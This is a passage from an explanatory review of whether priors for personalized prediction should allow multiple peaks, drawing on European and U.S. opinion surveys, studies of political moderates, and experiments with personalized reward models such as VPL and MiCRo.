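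The mixture also had an advantage it would lack in practice, because Vu and colleagues fitted two bell curves to populations they had generated from two bell curves. With real data, the number and shape of the components are uncertain, and methods for choosing them can go wrong. Some evidence suggests that fitting two components when the population has only one does little harm. When Ghidey and colleagues fitted a two-component mixture to a population with a single bell curve, the estimates looked much like those from the normal prior. However, Litière, Alonso and Molenberghs note a finding by Agresti and colleagues that a prior with no assumed shape can be less efficient than one whose assumed shape is close to the truth.

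Data from real people often can't show which shape is correct. McCulloch and Neuhaus took yes-or-no records of high blood pressure from 1,378 women over four visits and fitted models with four priors: a bell curve, a lopsided curve called an exponential, a flexible skewed curve and a set of three points. The estimated trend over the visits was almost the same with each prior, between 0.84 and 0.87. But the histograms of the women's individual estimates differed, and the exponential and three-point priors in particular gave shapes quite different from the bell curve's. Someone who saw only one histogram could easily mistake the prior's assumed shape for a finding about the women.

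The three-point prior fitted the blood-pressure data slightly better than the others, but that doesn't mean there are three kinds of women, since a few points can approximate a smooth curve. A more useful test is to hide some of each person's answers and see which prior predicts them best. Tanase and colleagues did part of this in their choice experiments on energy policies and messaging apps, using a hierarchical model common in consumer research. In both experiments, the individual estimates predicted held-out choices better than randomly chosen values did. But random values are easy to beat, and a test of the prior's shape would need to compare predictions of the same held-out choices under a normal prior and a mixture.

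## Survey evidence on whether contested opinions have two peaks

A two-peaked prior improves estimates only if the population has something like two peaks, an assumption built into the simulations. Opinion surveys can test this assumption only roughly, because in most of them each person answers a question once, and many offer only two to four answers.

### Eleven-point scales in Europe

The European Social Survey has interviewed people across Europe every two years since 2002, aiming for the equivalent of at least 1,500 respondents per country (800 in small ones). Gestefeld, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing attitude distributions to characterize attitude polarization in Europe*, analyzed 33 of its questions, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10, on subjects including immigration, European unification, trust in the police and personal happiness. They treated each question in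 each country and year separately, which gave them 4,155 distributions of answers.

A peak is any answer that is more common than the answers next to it. Typical distributions have more than two peaks, and as many as five. The peaks tend to appear at 0, at 2 or 3, at 5, at 7 or 8, and at 10, and hardly ever at 1, 4, 6 or 9. The middle answer, 5, is almost always a peak, and it is usually the most common answer unless opinion leans heavily to one side.

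The smaller peaks keep appearing at the same points on the scale, whereas chance would scatter them. Some could still be due to chance, since a gap of half a percentage point between two rare answers means little in a sample of 1,500.

Gestefeld and colleagues described this pattern with a model of five groups. Two are bell curves, one on each side of the scale, and the other three are spikes at exactly 0, 5 and 10. For the French answers on left and right in 2018, the bell curves are centered at 3.4 and 6.8 and contain 39 and 31 percent of people, and the spikes contain the remaining 30 percent. The model fits almost every distribution closely, but it has eight adjustable numbers to match eleven percentages, so a close fit is weak evidence that there are really five groups.

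Whether a prior needs five components depends on what causes the spikes. People often treat the ends and the middle of a scale as special, using 10 as a plain "yes" and 5 to express neutrality, mixed feelings or lack of interest. If such habits cause the spikes, they belong in the likelihood, which describes how people turn their opinions into answers, and two components may be enough for the prior. If some people hold a middle position and give the same answer each time they are asked, the prior needs a component for them. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with only one answer per person.

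The size of the middle group greatly affects individual estimates. In the earlier example, 2 percent of people were at zero, between two large camps. Someone whose ten answers averaged zero had only about a 10 percent chance of belonging to the middle group. If that group were a fifth of the population, the chance would be 59 percent.

None of the 4,155 distributions comes close to having only two equal blocks of people. Gestefeld and colleagues measure spread by the average distance between two randomly chosen people's answers, scaled so that a population split evenly between 0 and 10 scores 1. A population spread evenly over all eleven answers would score 0.73. On European unification in 2018, 18 of the 19 countries scored lower than that, from 0.46 in Norway to 0.67 in Austria. Only Serbia scored higher, at 0.84, and its distribution has roughly three peaks. Britain came twelfth, at 0.57,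 two years after its referendum on leaving the European Union.

A high score doesn't show that there are two camps, because the measure captures only spread. Several other common measures of polarization, including the standard deviation, have the same limitation and give almost the same results across the 4,155 distributions.

### Abortion in the United States

None of the 33 European questions is about abortion, which scholars have often called the issue that most divides Americans. In May 2026, Gallup found that 49 percent of Americans considered abortion morally acceptable, 41 percent considered it morally wrong, and 8 percent thought it depended on the situation.

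A graded question gives more detail. The earlier figures below come from the trend table in Gallup (2026). The latest are Gallup's as quoted by Live Action, an anti-abortion campaign group.

| Poll | Legal in any circumstances | Legal in most | Legal in only a few | Illegal in all | Total for the two middle answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1994 | 33% | 13% | 38% | 13% | 51% |
| August 1997 | 22% | 12% | 48% | 15% | 60% |
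| May 2026 | 33% | 15% | 32% | 17% | 47% |

Between September 1994 and January 2000, the two middle answers drew 50 to 60 percent in each of nine polls. Nearly half of Americans still fall between the extremes on this question. The two most common answers in 2026 were "any circumstances" and "only a few", so the apparent peaks are not at opposite ends.

The General Social Survey's six questions about abortion in particular circumstances seem to show a sharper division. Researchers often score each respondent from 0 to 6 by counting yes answers, and for over forty years about 40 percent of Americans have scored 6. Cowan, Hout and Perrett (2021), in *Updating A Time-Series of Survey Questions*, suspected that this group was less uniform than it looked. They added questions to the 2018 survey on morality, state law, insurance coverage and the help people would give a friend or relative who had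 decided to have an abortion.

The new answers revealed differences among people with identical scores. Only about half of those who approved of abortion in all six circumstances would help to pay for one. Among those who approved in none, 66 percent would offer emotional support and 30 percent would help with arrangements such as a ride or childcare. When the survey asked whether abortion should remain legal "or would you say it depends", more people chose "it depends" than either definite answer, and the same happened with the moral question. That share is much higher than Gallup's 8 percent, probably largely because this survey offered "it depends" in the question itself. The two surveys were also eight years apart, on either side of the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*.

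Combining the old and new questions gave a nearly flat distribution of scores. Cowan and colleagues take this as evidence against polarization, since two camps should produce a peak at each end.

The flatness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shape of such a scale depends on which questions go into it. Suppose everyone who says yes to a question also says yes to all the easier ones. On the six old questions, 84 percent of respondents followed this pattern exactly. The share of people with each score is then the difference between the percentages saying yes to two neighboring questions, when the questions are ranked by difficulty. If six questions get 90, 88, 86, 46, 44 and 42 percent yes, then 40 percent of people score 3, another 42 percent score 6, and few score anything else. If six other questions put to the same people get 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15 percent, the scores are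 almost perfectly flat.

The earlier cluster of responses at the maximum was partly a product of the questions, and the new flat distribution may be too. The direct answers are better evidence that many Americans hold qualified views, but people with very different positions could choose "it depends", from those who would permit abortion only to save the woman's life to those who would forbid it only late in pregnancy.

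### What ordered answers can't settle

Sociologists have argued about a similar problem in another American survey, the National Election Study, which asks when the law should permit abortion and offers four answers, from never to always. In 1996, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson numbered the answers 1 to 4 and tracked their variance and kurtosis over time. They treated lower kurtosis as a sign that opinion was splitting into two groups. They concluded that opinion on abortion had polarized between 1972 and 1994, but found no such trend on race, gender, crime or sexual morality.

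Mouw and Sobel (2001), in *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization*, objected that the numbers assigned to the answers are arbitrary. The answers have an order, but nothing shows that the first step up from "never" is as large as the second. The survey had also changed its wording in 1980, and the new wording made the same people look more divided. Among the 1,320 people who answered both versions that year, the variance was 0.98 on the old version and 1.14 on the new one.

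Their alternative assumes that each person has an unobserved position on a line, that three boundaries divide the line into the four answers, and that positions follow a bell curve each year. They then test whether the bell curve widened over time. It did not widen from 1972 to 1980. For 1980 to 1994, the model fitted only if the boundary between the two most permissive answers moved after 1989, when a Supreme Court decision allowed states to restrict access to abortion, and with that change the width stayed constant. If the boundary stayed fixed, the models fitted poorly but suggested that opinion was more spread out in the 1990s than in most of the 1980s. Mouw and Sobel give good reasons for moving the boundary, including that the model fitted best when it moved at the date they had expected, but they concede that a critic could reject the move.

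The analysis can't show whether there are two camps, because it assumes one peak. The preferred model has an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 1.01, and the third column below shows its boundaries before 1990. The last column shows the boundaries that would produce the same percentages if the population were instead the two camps from the earlier examples, centered at −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 each.

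| When should the law permit abortion? | Share of answers | Positions, if there is one bell curve | Positions, if there are two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 13% | below −1 | below −2.33 |
| Only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life | 31% | −1 to 0 | −2.33 to −1.41 |
| For other reasons, if the need is clearly established | 19% | 0 to 0.49 | −1.41 to 1.68 |
| Always | 37% | above 0.49 | above 1.68 |

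The answers have two peaks, at 31 and 37 percent, even when the population has only one, because the third answer covers a narrow stretch of the line. In the two-camp version, that answer covers a very wide stretch with few people in it. Surveying more people wouldn't show which version is right, because the boundaries between answers can be placed to reproduce the four percentages exactly for any smooth distribution of positions.

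Attitudes have no natural unit. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another keeps everyone in the same order but can create or remove a peak. A system that predicts choices can avoid this problem by measuring people's behavior, specifically how often they say yes. Several answers from each person can help show whether many people say yes about half the time, within the limits described earlier.

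### Response times as extra evidence

Yes-or-no answers contain even less information than graded ones. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) point out that, without further assumptions, they show only how many people are on each side. They propose also recording how long each person takes to answer. Many experiments have found that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so slow answers should tend to come from people near the dividing line.

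If everyone takes t seconds to answer when their position is a distance d(t) from the line, then

$$\text{share saying yes within } t \text{ seconds} = \text{share of people at or above } d(t)$$

An analyst who knows d(t) can apply this at every value of t, do the same for the noes, and recover the whole distribution of positions.

Suppose that people within 1 point of zero take more than three seconds to answer, and everyone else answers faster. If the population is the two camps at −2 and +2, about 2 percent of answers will be slow. If it is a single bell curve with the same mean and variance, 37 percent will be slow. Both populations split 50/50 between yes and no, so only the response times distinguish them.

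The result depends on knowing that three seconds corresponds to 1 point. If only people within 0.06 points of zero hesitated for that long, the bell curve would also produce about 2 percent slow answers. Knowing only that stronger views produce faster answers is therefore not enough to count the peaks, because the analyst can still stretch the line. Benkert and colleagues' general rule is that the data can establish a property of the distribution only if the property holds under every stretching the analyst's assumptions allow.

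To compare two groups, it is enough to assume that strength of feeling affects response speed in the same way in both. The group with more slow answers then has more people close to indifference. Benkert and colleagues used this idea to predict which groups in an existing experiment would respond more strongly to a treatment, and were right in the overwhelming majority of comparisons. They suggest that the method could also detect polarized political attitudes, but their three applications concern other subjects.

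The method's assumptions may be harder to meet on political questions. Comparing people's response times with their times on a simple baseline question can correct for slow reading, but not for a confusing question that slows one group more than another. Familiarity could also affect response times. Someone who settled on a moderate view of abortion years ago may answer immediately, and the method would then wrongly classify her as having strong feelings.

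### Camps that appear only across issues

All of this evidence concerns one question or one scale at a time. But a population can have a single peak on every issue and still contain two camps, if people's views on different issues go together. In this hypothetical example, each cell gives the percentage of people with that pair of views:

| | Restrictive on issue B | In the middle on B | Permissive on B |
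|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive on issue A | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| In the middle on A | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Permissive on A | 0 | 12 | 20 |

On either issue alone, the middle is the most common position, held by 36 percent of people, compared with 32 percent on each side. But the most common pairs of views are restrictive on both issues and permissive on both, and only 12 percent of people are in the middle on both.

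A system with a separate prior for each issue would predict that about 20 percent of people are restrictive on one issue and permissive on the other, although nobody is. Given that someone is restrictive on A, it would still assign her a 32 percent chance of being restrictive on B, when the correct figure is 62.5 percent.

Campbell and Ackland (2026), in *A computational model of spatial politics*, describe a version with continuous opinions. Two camps of equal size have their centers at (m, m) and (−m, −m), and opinions within each camp vary with standard deviation σ on each issue. On one issue the centers are 2m apart, but on the plane formed by both issues they are 2√2 × m apart. Because two equal bell curves merge unless their centers are more than 2σ apart, each issue has one peak and the pair has two when m is between 0.71σ and σ. (The values printed in the paper, m = 0.3 and σ = 1,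 are outside this range and give a single peak in both cases.)

With more issues, the camps can be even harder to see on each one. If views within a camp are independent from issue to issue, the distance between the centers grows with the square root of the number of issues. With m equal to half of σ, two peaks appear once at least five issues are considered together, although each issue alone has only one peak. Someone who knew a person's exact position on one issue would identify her camp correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for someone who knew her positions on ten.

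Real opinions are correlated to some extent. Cowan and colleagues expected their new abortion questions to measure several distinct attitudes, but the answers mostly varied along a single dimension, which was closely related to party. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 73 percent of Democrats considered abortion morally acceptable, compared with 18 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of independents. The national figure was also 49 percent, which makes it a poor guess for members of either party.

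Evidence from a wider range of policies gives less support to the idea of two camps. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), in *A political spectrograph*, asked 508 Americans to place themselves on a fine-grained scale from liberal to conservative and to say how much they agreed with ten policy positions. The self-placements were spread fairly evenly across the scale, but people's average answers on the policies clustered slightly left of center. If the ten policies had divided people into two camps like those in the calculation above, these averages would have shown a clear gap in the middle. However, a person with strong views in different directions can also have an average near the center.

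### Which questions fit the two-camp picture

None of this survey evidence closely matches the convenient example of two equal camps with almost nobody between them. The left-right scale in Norway in 2018 is one of the closer matches, since Gestefeld and colleagues found two clear groups among the people outside the spikes. Many European political questions have broad groups on both sides and many people at the midpoint. A prior for such questions should allow for a middle group, at least until repeated answers show whether those people hold a middle position or have no opinion. Otherwise, the system would push them toward one side.

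U.S. opinion on abortion is better described as lopsided. Sabin-Miller and colleagues asked a policy question about abortion and found that liberals' answers clustered tightly while conservatives' were widely spread. Answers to Gallup's graded question follow a similar pattern, with a third of people choosing "any circumstances" and most of the rest divided among three more restrictive options. These results suggest a mixture of one narrow component and one wide one, somewhat like the skewed population in the simulations by Vu and colleagues.

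The two-camp picture is more plausible for sets of issues on which the parties have taken opposite sides. A person's party, or her answer on one of those issues, then helps predict her answers on the others, even if most people are near the middle on each. The two-camp picture is least suited to questions such as personal happiness, on which Europeans differed less than on any of the other 32 questions. If the only data on a question are one yes-or-no answer per person, an even split is compatible with all of these shapes, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer a two-peaked prior.

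## Survey evidence on whether people scored as moderates hold moderate views

In many surveys, people answer yes-or-no questions about dozens of issues, and researchers combine each person's answers into a single score from liberal to conservative. A score near the center may reflect moderate views on every issue, or strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others. Averaging one person's answers across issues can therefore produce a misleading midpoint, as can averaging across people.

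*Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) gives an example with one voter and one legislator. The voter holds an extreme liberal view on one issue and an extreme conservative view on another, so she scores exactly in the middle. The legislator holds mildly conservative views on both issues and gets the most conservative score possible. The scores measure how consistently each person takes one side, not how far their views are from the center.

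### A mixture of three types

In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how many people with middling scores hold middling views. They fitted a mixture model with three types of respondent to American surveys of 285,485 people from 2010 to 2018.

| Type | Chance of a conservative answer to question j | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Line ("Downsian") | Λ(β_j(x − α_j)) | 72.8% |
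| Shared pattern ("Conversian") | λ_j | 20.7% |
| Random ("inattentive") | 1/2 | 6.5% |

Each member of the line type has a position x on a single line from liberal to conservative. Λ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, α_j is the position at which someone is equally likely to give either answer, and β_j measures how sharply the question divides people. Members of the shared-pattern type have no position and all have the same probability λ_j of giving a conservative answer to question j, independent of their answers to other questions. The names refer to Anthony Downs, who described voters as positions on a line, and Philip Converse, who argued that most people's opinions aren't organized that way.

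Suppose a survey has three questions, ordered from the one with the least popular conservative answer to the one with the most popular. Under the model, if there is no noise, anyone on the line who gives a conservative answer to one question also gives conservative answers to all later ones. Only four of the eight possible patterns fit this rule: LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC, where L is a liberal answer and C a conservative one. A moderate on the line answers LLC or LCC. Someone who answers CLL has equally mixed answers, but their pattern doesn't fit the line.

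With noisy answers, the model compares probabilities. For the line type it doesn't know x, so it averages over the distribution f of positions:

$$L_{\text{line}} = \int \prod_j p_j(x)^{y_j}\,(1-p_j(x))^{1-y_j} f(x)\,dx$$

Here p_j(x) is the probability in the first row of the table, and y_j is 1 for a conservative answer and 0 for a liberal one. The usual mixture weights then give the probability that the person belongs to each type.

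Fowler and colleagues needed about 20 questions per person, because the estimated shares were badly biased with only ten. The line type's share ranged from 62 to 82 percent across the surveys. They define moderates as the middle third of the line type and conclude that the American electorate has many genuine moderates.

The 73 percent figure covers everyone, including consistent liberals and conservatives, whom the line fits well. Near the center, the estimated probability of belonging to the line type is much lower, though still above one-half at most positions in every survey. Most of the others near the center belong to the shared-pattern type. So even by Fowler and colleagues' own estimates, a large minority of the people who look moderate do not belong to the line type.

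### Evidence that the moderates are real

One check uses a 2010 survey that asked people whether they would abolish the minimum wage and whether they would raise it to $15 an hour. Someone who rejects both proposals has a position between them. Among the 770 people who answered both questions, the moderates on the line were much more likely than the other groups to reject both proposals.

This is more direct evidence of moderation than a mix of answers on unrelated issues. However, someone who rejects both proposals could want a minimum wage anywhere between $0 and $15. The two answers were also among the 133 that the model used to classify people, though they would have had little influence. Fowler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared pairs of questions from the whole survey, but the model had already used all of those answers.

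Another check avoids this problem by using policy questions that played no part in the classification, which 2,584 respondents answered in 2014. Fowler and colleagues called a position extreme if fewer than 35 percent of people took it. The moderates on the left-right line took such positions much less often than the liberals and conservatives. This is probably the study's strongest evidence that these moderates hold moderate views, because people with strong views in both directions should often take unpopular positions.

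A position's popularity doesn't determine how extreme it is. For example, 85 percent of respondents in the 2016 to 2018 surveys supported "three strikes" prison sentences, a far-reaching policy.

Fowler and colleagues also report how each group answered 14 policy questions in those surveys. On repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, 94 percent of the conservatives on the line gave the conservative answer, compared with 48 percent of the moderates and 4 percent of the liberals. The moderates' nearly even split, like one from a pooled reward model, could mean that each was undecided or that they held strong and opposite views.

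Fowler and colleagues also estimate that the moderates' votes in congressional elections are four to five times as responsive to the candidates' ideologies as those of liberals and conservatives. This responsiveness makes the moderates politically important, but it doesn't show that they hold moderate views, because the shared-pattern type is at least as responsive.

### A line fits more people than a point

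Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, argue that the comparison among the three types is uneven. The line type can describe many kinds of people because each has a different position, but everyone in the shared-pattern type has the same probabilities, which makes it equivalent to a group of people who all hold a single position.

Fowler and colleagues describe the same geometry in their *Supplementary Information for "Moderates"*. Apart from the random type, their model amounts to placing people on a plane, with the line type along one line and the shared-pattern type at one point away from it. The model assigns everyone to a type, and most people on the plane will be closer to the line than to the point.

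In an invented example, a survey has ten economic and ten social questions, each with its dividing point at the center of the line. Positions on the line follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and β is 2 for every question. The shared pattern is a 90 percent chance of a liberal answer to each economic question and a 90 percent chance of a conservative answer to each social one. The three types have the shares that Fowler and colleagues estimated.

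A man who gives all 20 of the answers expected under the shared pattern, liberal on every economic question and conservative on every social one, is almost certain to be assigned to the shared-pattern type. The line describes him and a woman who gives the opposite answers equally badly. But under the shared pattern, the probability of her answers is 0.1 to the power 20, so the model practically rules out that type for her.

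The random type and the line type remain. If she is the random type, the probability of her answers is 0.5 to the power 20, or about one in a million. The probability is the same for someone at the exact center of the line, but the average over all positions on the line is only 22 percent as large. Since the line type is about 11 times as common as the random type, the model gives her a 71 percent chance of being the line type and places her at the center of the line. For someone there, it predicts a 50 percent chance of either answer to every question, even though her answers followed a clear pattern.

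Averaging over positions penalizes the line for its flexibility by a factor of about five, but that is trivial compared with how badly the point fits her.

Broockman and Lauderdale found the same asymmetry in a simulated survey of 2,500 people whose views varied on two related dimensions. The model assigned people who were liberal on the first and conservative on the second to one type, and people with the reverse combination to the other. When they mapped the real surveys onto two dimensions, the shared-pattern type was always a narrow cluster to one side of the line. The cluster's political leaning changed from year to year, which suggests it isn't a stable group of voters.

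### How many people the model misplaces

To measure how large the problem could be, Broockman and Lauderdale's main simulation generated 5,000 respondents from each of three processes. Each answered 75 yes-or-no questions, five in each of 15 issue areas.

- In the non-ideological group, a person's views in one area were unrelated to their views in any other.
- In the partly ideological group, a position on a single line accounted for half of the variation in each area.
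- In the fully ideological group, that position determined a person's views in every area.

The model assigned about three-quarters of the non-ideological respondents to the line. They were about twice as likely as the other two groups to be classified as moderates, although all three groups had the same share of moderate views on individual issues. Views that differ from one issue area to another tend to cancel out, which puts people near the middle of the line.

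Broockman and Lauderdale chose the simulated population, and unrelated views in 15 areas are especially hard to capture for a model that gives each voter only one point, so this result doesn't mean that the model misplaces three-quarters of real non-ideological voters. They report similar results under other settings and when they simulated voters whose views depended on their attitudes toward social groups.

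In another simulation, they generated artificial surveys with the same sample sizes and the same correlations between questions as the real ones, but drew every respondent from a single bell curve in many dimensions, so there were no separate types to find. The model still assigned about the same share of people to the line as it had in the real surveys. The estimated share therefore seems to depend mainly on how strongly answers to different questions correlate, and the 73 percent figure can't show that about three-quarters of Americans are a distinct type of voter.

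Fowler and colleagues had also run simulations and concluded that the model recovered the shares well with enough questions. But they measured accuracy against the model's own estimates from a full set of 32 questions, so their test could not detect any errors in those estimates.

They also fitted a version that gave people of the line type positions on two dimensions. The shared-pattern type shrank, which they took as a sign that public opinion is more structured than their main result implied. Broockman and Lauderdale point out that a plane is even more flexible than a line, so the model would assign more people to that type whether or not opinion had a two-dimensional structure.

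Mixture priors can fail in the same way. If one component covers a wide range of people and the others are narrow, the model tends to assign people who fit no component well to the wide one. That component's estimated share then includes people it describes badly, and the system makes poor, overconfident predictions about them.

Adding components helps only in simple cases. In the invented example, a second component with the opposite views would place the woman correctly. But 15 issue areas with two sides each produce 32,768 possible combinations, far too many for each to have its own component.

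### Questions with a moderate option

None of this shows how many people actually hold moderate views. Broockman measured that more directly with a survey that offered seven specific policies on each of 12 issues. Option 3 was the typical position of Democratic politicians, and option 5 was the typical position of Republican politicians. Option 4 lay between them and usually described current policy, while options 1, 2, 6 and 7 went further than most politicians in either party.

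On the typical issue, 18 percent of people chose the moderate option and about 45 percent chose one of the four outer options. The moderate share ranged from 5 percent on taxes to 30 percent on gun control. Yet most people's average over the 12 issues was close to 4, the moderate option.

A rough calculation shows how averaging a person's answers can hide extreme ones. Suppose every issue had the same distribution of answers as the typical one, and the correlation between a person's answers on any two issues were 0.13, the average Broockman found. Then 45 percent of individual answers would be below 2.5 or above 5.5, but only about 6 percent of people would have an average in those ranges.

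Broockman also gave the same people 21 yes-or-no questions and calculated a conventional ideology score. People who scored near the center chose the outer options at least as often as consistent liberals and conservatives did. This conflicts with Fowler and colleagues' finding that moderates on the line rarely take extreme positions. They suggest that the difference comes from people who answer at random, who score near the center and often choose unpopular positions. This may explain part of the difference, but by their own estimates, random answerers are a small share of the people near the center.

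The two studies also define extreme positions differently. Broockman's definition depends on what politicians support, while Fowler and colleagues' depends on how many respondents agree. A policy can be more extreme than either party's position and still be popular, so both results could be right.

The 18 percent figure may understate how common moderate views are. Someone who picked options at random would choose the moderate one 14 percent of the time and an outer one 57 percent of the time, so careless answers make opinion look more extreme than it is. The definition of moderate is also narrow, since many people would call a typical party position fairly moderate. Options 3, 4 and 5, which include those positions, together drew 56 percent of answers.

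Broockman and Lauderdale cite several other studies that found a smaller role for ideology. In one, by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, people's positions on the liberal-conservative line explain about 25 percent of the stable variation in their opinions. In another, by Ahler and Broockman, 30 percent of voters preferred candidates who matched their overall ideology over candidates who shared their particular mix of views. Broockman and Lauderdale also cite Broockman's earlier study as finding that one dimension explains about 30 percent of the variation, although his 2015 manuscript gives 59 percent.

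These percentages can't be compared directly with Fowler and colleagues' 73 percent, because a line could be the best of three descriptions for 73 percent of people and still explain only a quarter of the variation in their opinions.

### Newer evidence from 2026

The data journalist G. Elliott Morris (2026) reports in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation* that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party in their own words, then used a language model to sort the answers into five groups. Only 7 percent of all respondents, and 8 percent of those who called themselves moderate, described a moderate party.

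That is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. People who call themselves moderate aren't necessarily the ones who score near the center. Two of the other groups, together 38 percent of respondents, were people concerned about affordability and people opposed to the political system. Someone who wants a party to bring down prices may hold moderate views on most issues, but each answer could go into only one group.

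Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested how mixed opinions affect votes in a 2026 preprint, *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?* They showed 6,000 people presidential candidates with randomly assigned policy positions. Candidates who moved toward the other party's position gained votes when their own party's position was unpopular, but saw no effect or lost votes when their party's position had majority support. A small overall effect could conceal large, opposite responses, because candidates gained some voters and lost others who had preferred the original position.

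### Asking more than once

More yes-or-no questions on different issues would measure a person's average position more precisely, but each answer would still show only which side she takes on that issue. Researchers can infer moderation from a mix of such answers only if they assume that a single ideological scale explains people's views across issues, which is the point in dispute.

Graded questions with a specific moderate option avoid that assumption. So do several yes-or-no questions about the same policy, such as the pair on the minimum wage. With either format, a person's answer may still be careless or a passing thought.

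Repeating the questions helps to separate settled views from noise. Broockman and Lauderdale write the answer of person i to question j at time t as

$$y_{ijt} = \beta_j(x_i - \alpha_j) + \nu_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is the view that the person's position on the line predicts. The second, ν, is a lasting difference between her view on this issue and that prediction, as with a conservative who consistently supports abortion rights. The third, ε, is noise that changes each time she answers. Researchers can't tell ν and ε apart if they ask each question only once.

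Broockman asked 515 people his graded questions twice within about two months. The two answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.13 for answers on different issues. If a single ideological dimension explained everything except noise, the two correlations would be about the same.

They also allow a rough division of the variation, if every issue is assumed to be related to the line equally strongly. The line accounts for about 13 percent, which is what answers on different issues share. Lasting views on particular issues account for another 43 percent (0.56 minus 0.13), and noise for the remaining 44. The line therefore accounts for about 23 percent of the stable part (0.13/0.56). Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan estimated a similar 25 percent, but they used Broockman's data, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

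On these figures, noise is a large part of any single answer, but most of the stable part is specific to the issue. A system that treats every departure from a person's overall ideology as noise would discard more than three-quarters of their stable views and pull their predicted answers toward the middle of the ideological scale.

Repeating survey questions has limits of its own. People may remember and repeat their earlier answers, which would make noise look like a settled view, and some may misread a question the same way each time. Classifying individuals also takes much more data than dividing a whole population's variation into its sources. Broockman and Lauderdale say it would require a survey that asks the same questions about many issues over several rounds, and that such a survey is feasible but not yet available.

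## Experiments with reward models and moral-choice models that learn from many people

Opinion surveys describe how views are distributed, but an AI system also has to predict what one person will choose next. Researchers can test this by counting how many of a person's held-out choices a model predicts correctly. Models that learn about individuals have sometimes beaten pooled models by a wide margin when researchers built the disagreement into the data, but the gains have been small or absent with real people.

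### A single-peaked prior for moral dilemmas

An early test used the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, where each option kills different characters. Kim and colleagues described each outcome by features of the characters it spares, such as being young, elderly or a doctor. They represented a respondent's values as the weights she puts on these 18 features.

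The prior for those weights is a multivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve over several quantities at once. Its center is the group's average weights, and its covariances describe how the weights vary together across respondents. If respondents who care most about infants also care most about pregnant women, an answer about infants shifts the estimate for pregnant women too. The model needs the covariances because it has to estimate 18 weights from eight yes-or-no answers.

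Kim and colleagues took the first 13 decisions of each of 10,000 respondents and sampled groups of 4 to 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight decisions and predicted the other five. The model's accuracy rose with group size. They report that it was more accurate than two pooled models and a model that treated every respondent separately, although they give the accuracies only as a graph. The result supports using other people's decisions to help predict a person's choices when few of that person's own decisions are available. It doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better, because every model in the comparison had a bell-shaped prior.

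Response times give a little evidence on that point. Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model predicted a roughly 50 percent chance of swerving. If the prior had placed many people with firm views at a midpoint, the model would have predicted 50 percent for choices they made quickly. Many of the near-even predictions therefore probably reflected real hesitation. But this pattern is an average and could hide a minority whose preferences the model estimated poorly.

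### Users with conflicting goals

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the failure of pooled reward models described earlier. In its example, some users want detailed replies and others want short ones.

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) gives each user a hidden variable z. One neural network takes a few of the user's comparisons as input and produces a probability distribution over z, and another scores responses given z. Training favors accurate predictions and penalizes distributions that are far from a common prior. The only extra data VPL needs is several comparisons from the same person.

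Preferences can have more than one peak even when the prior on z has only one. The scoring network could score long replies higher when z is positive and short replies higher when it is negative, which would divide people drawn from a single bell curve into two groups with opposite preferences. The objection to bell-shaped priors is therefore weaker for a flexible neural network than for the shrinkage formula, where the prior applies directly to the person's position.

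Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks, all with users whose preferences conflicted. They found that systems trained on averaged rewards could fail to achieve any user's goal, while VPL recovered the separate goals. On the language tasks, they report that VPL improved on existing methods by 10 to 25 percent.

Later comparisons are less favorable to VPL. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that VPL did worse than an ordinary pooled model on all three of their datasets. VPL scored 86.6 percent against the pooled model's 90.4 on PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated, and 59.2 against 60.1 on PRISM, which records the choices of real participants from 75 countries. They cite posterior collapse as one possible explanation,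 in which the network has so few answers per user that it stops using them and gives everyone nearly the same z.

### Mixtures of reward models

A mixture handles conflicting preferences more explicitly by training several reward models and deciding how much weight to give each. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that if preferences come from several groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data or flexibility can remove.

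Suppose two groups of equal size prefer response A to response B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The best a pooled model can do is predict 50 percent for everyone, which gives an average log loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to what people actually chose) of 0.69. A model given each person's group would have a loss of 0.33. But a mixture model without information about the person would also predict 50 percent and have a loss of 0.69, so all of the improvement in this example comes from information about the user.

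MiCRo gets information about a user's preferences from the request. Its first stage trains several scoring heads on top of an existing reward model. The weight given to each head depends on the prompt, and a penalty pulls the weights toward equal shares. The second stage adjusts the weights using text that states what the user cares about, such as clarity or humor. This stage needs 50 labeled examples per criterion, but no earlier answers from the individual user.

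| Average accuracy | Single reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (five criteria) | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR (nine criteria) | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |

On HelpSteer2, using several reward models brought no gain until the weights depended on context. On RPR, the fixed mixture already accounted for most of the average improvement, but accuracy fell in some categories. MiCRo raised accuracy on clarity from 47 to 92 percent but lowered it on storytelling from 84 to 75 percent.

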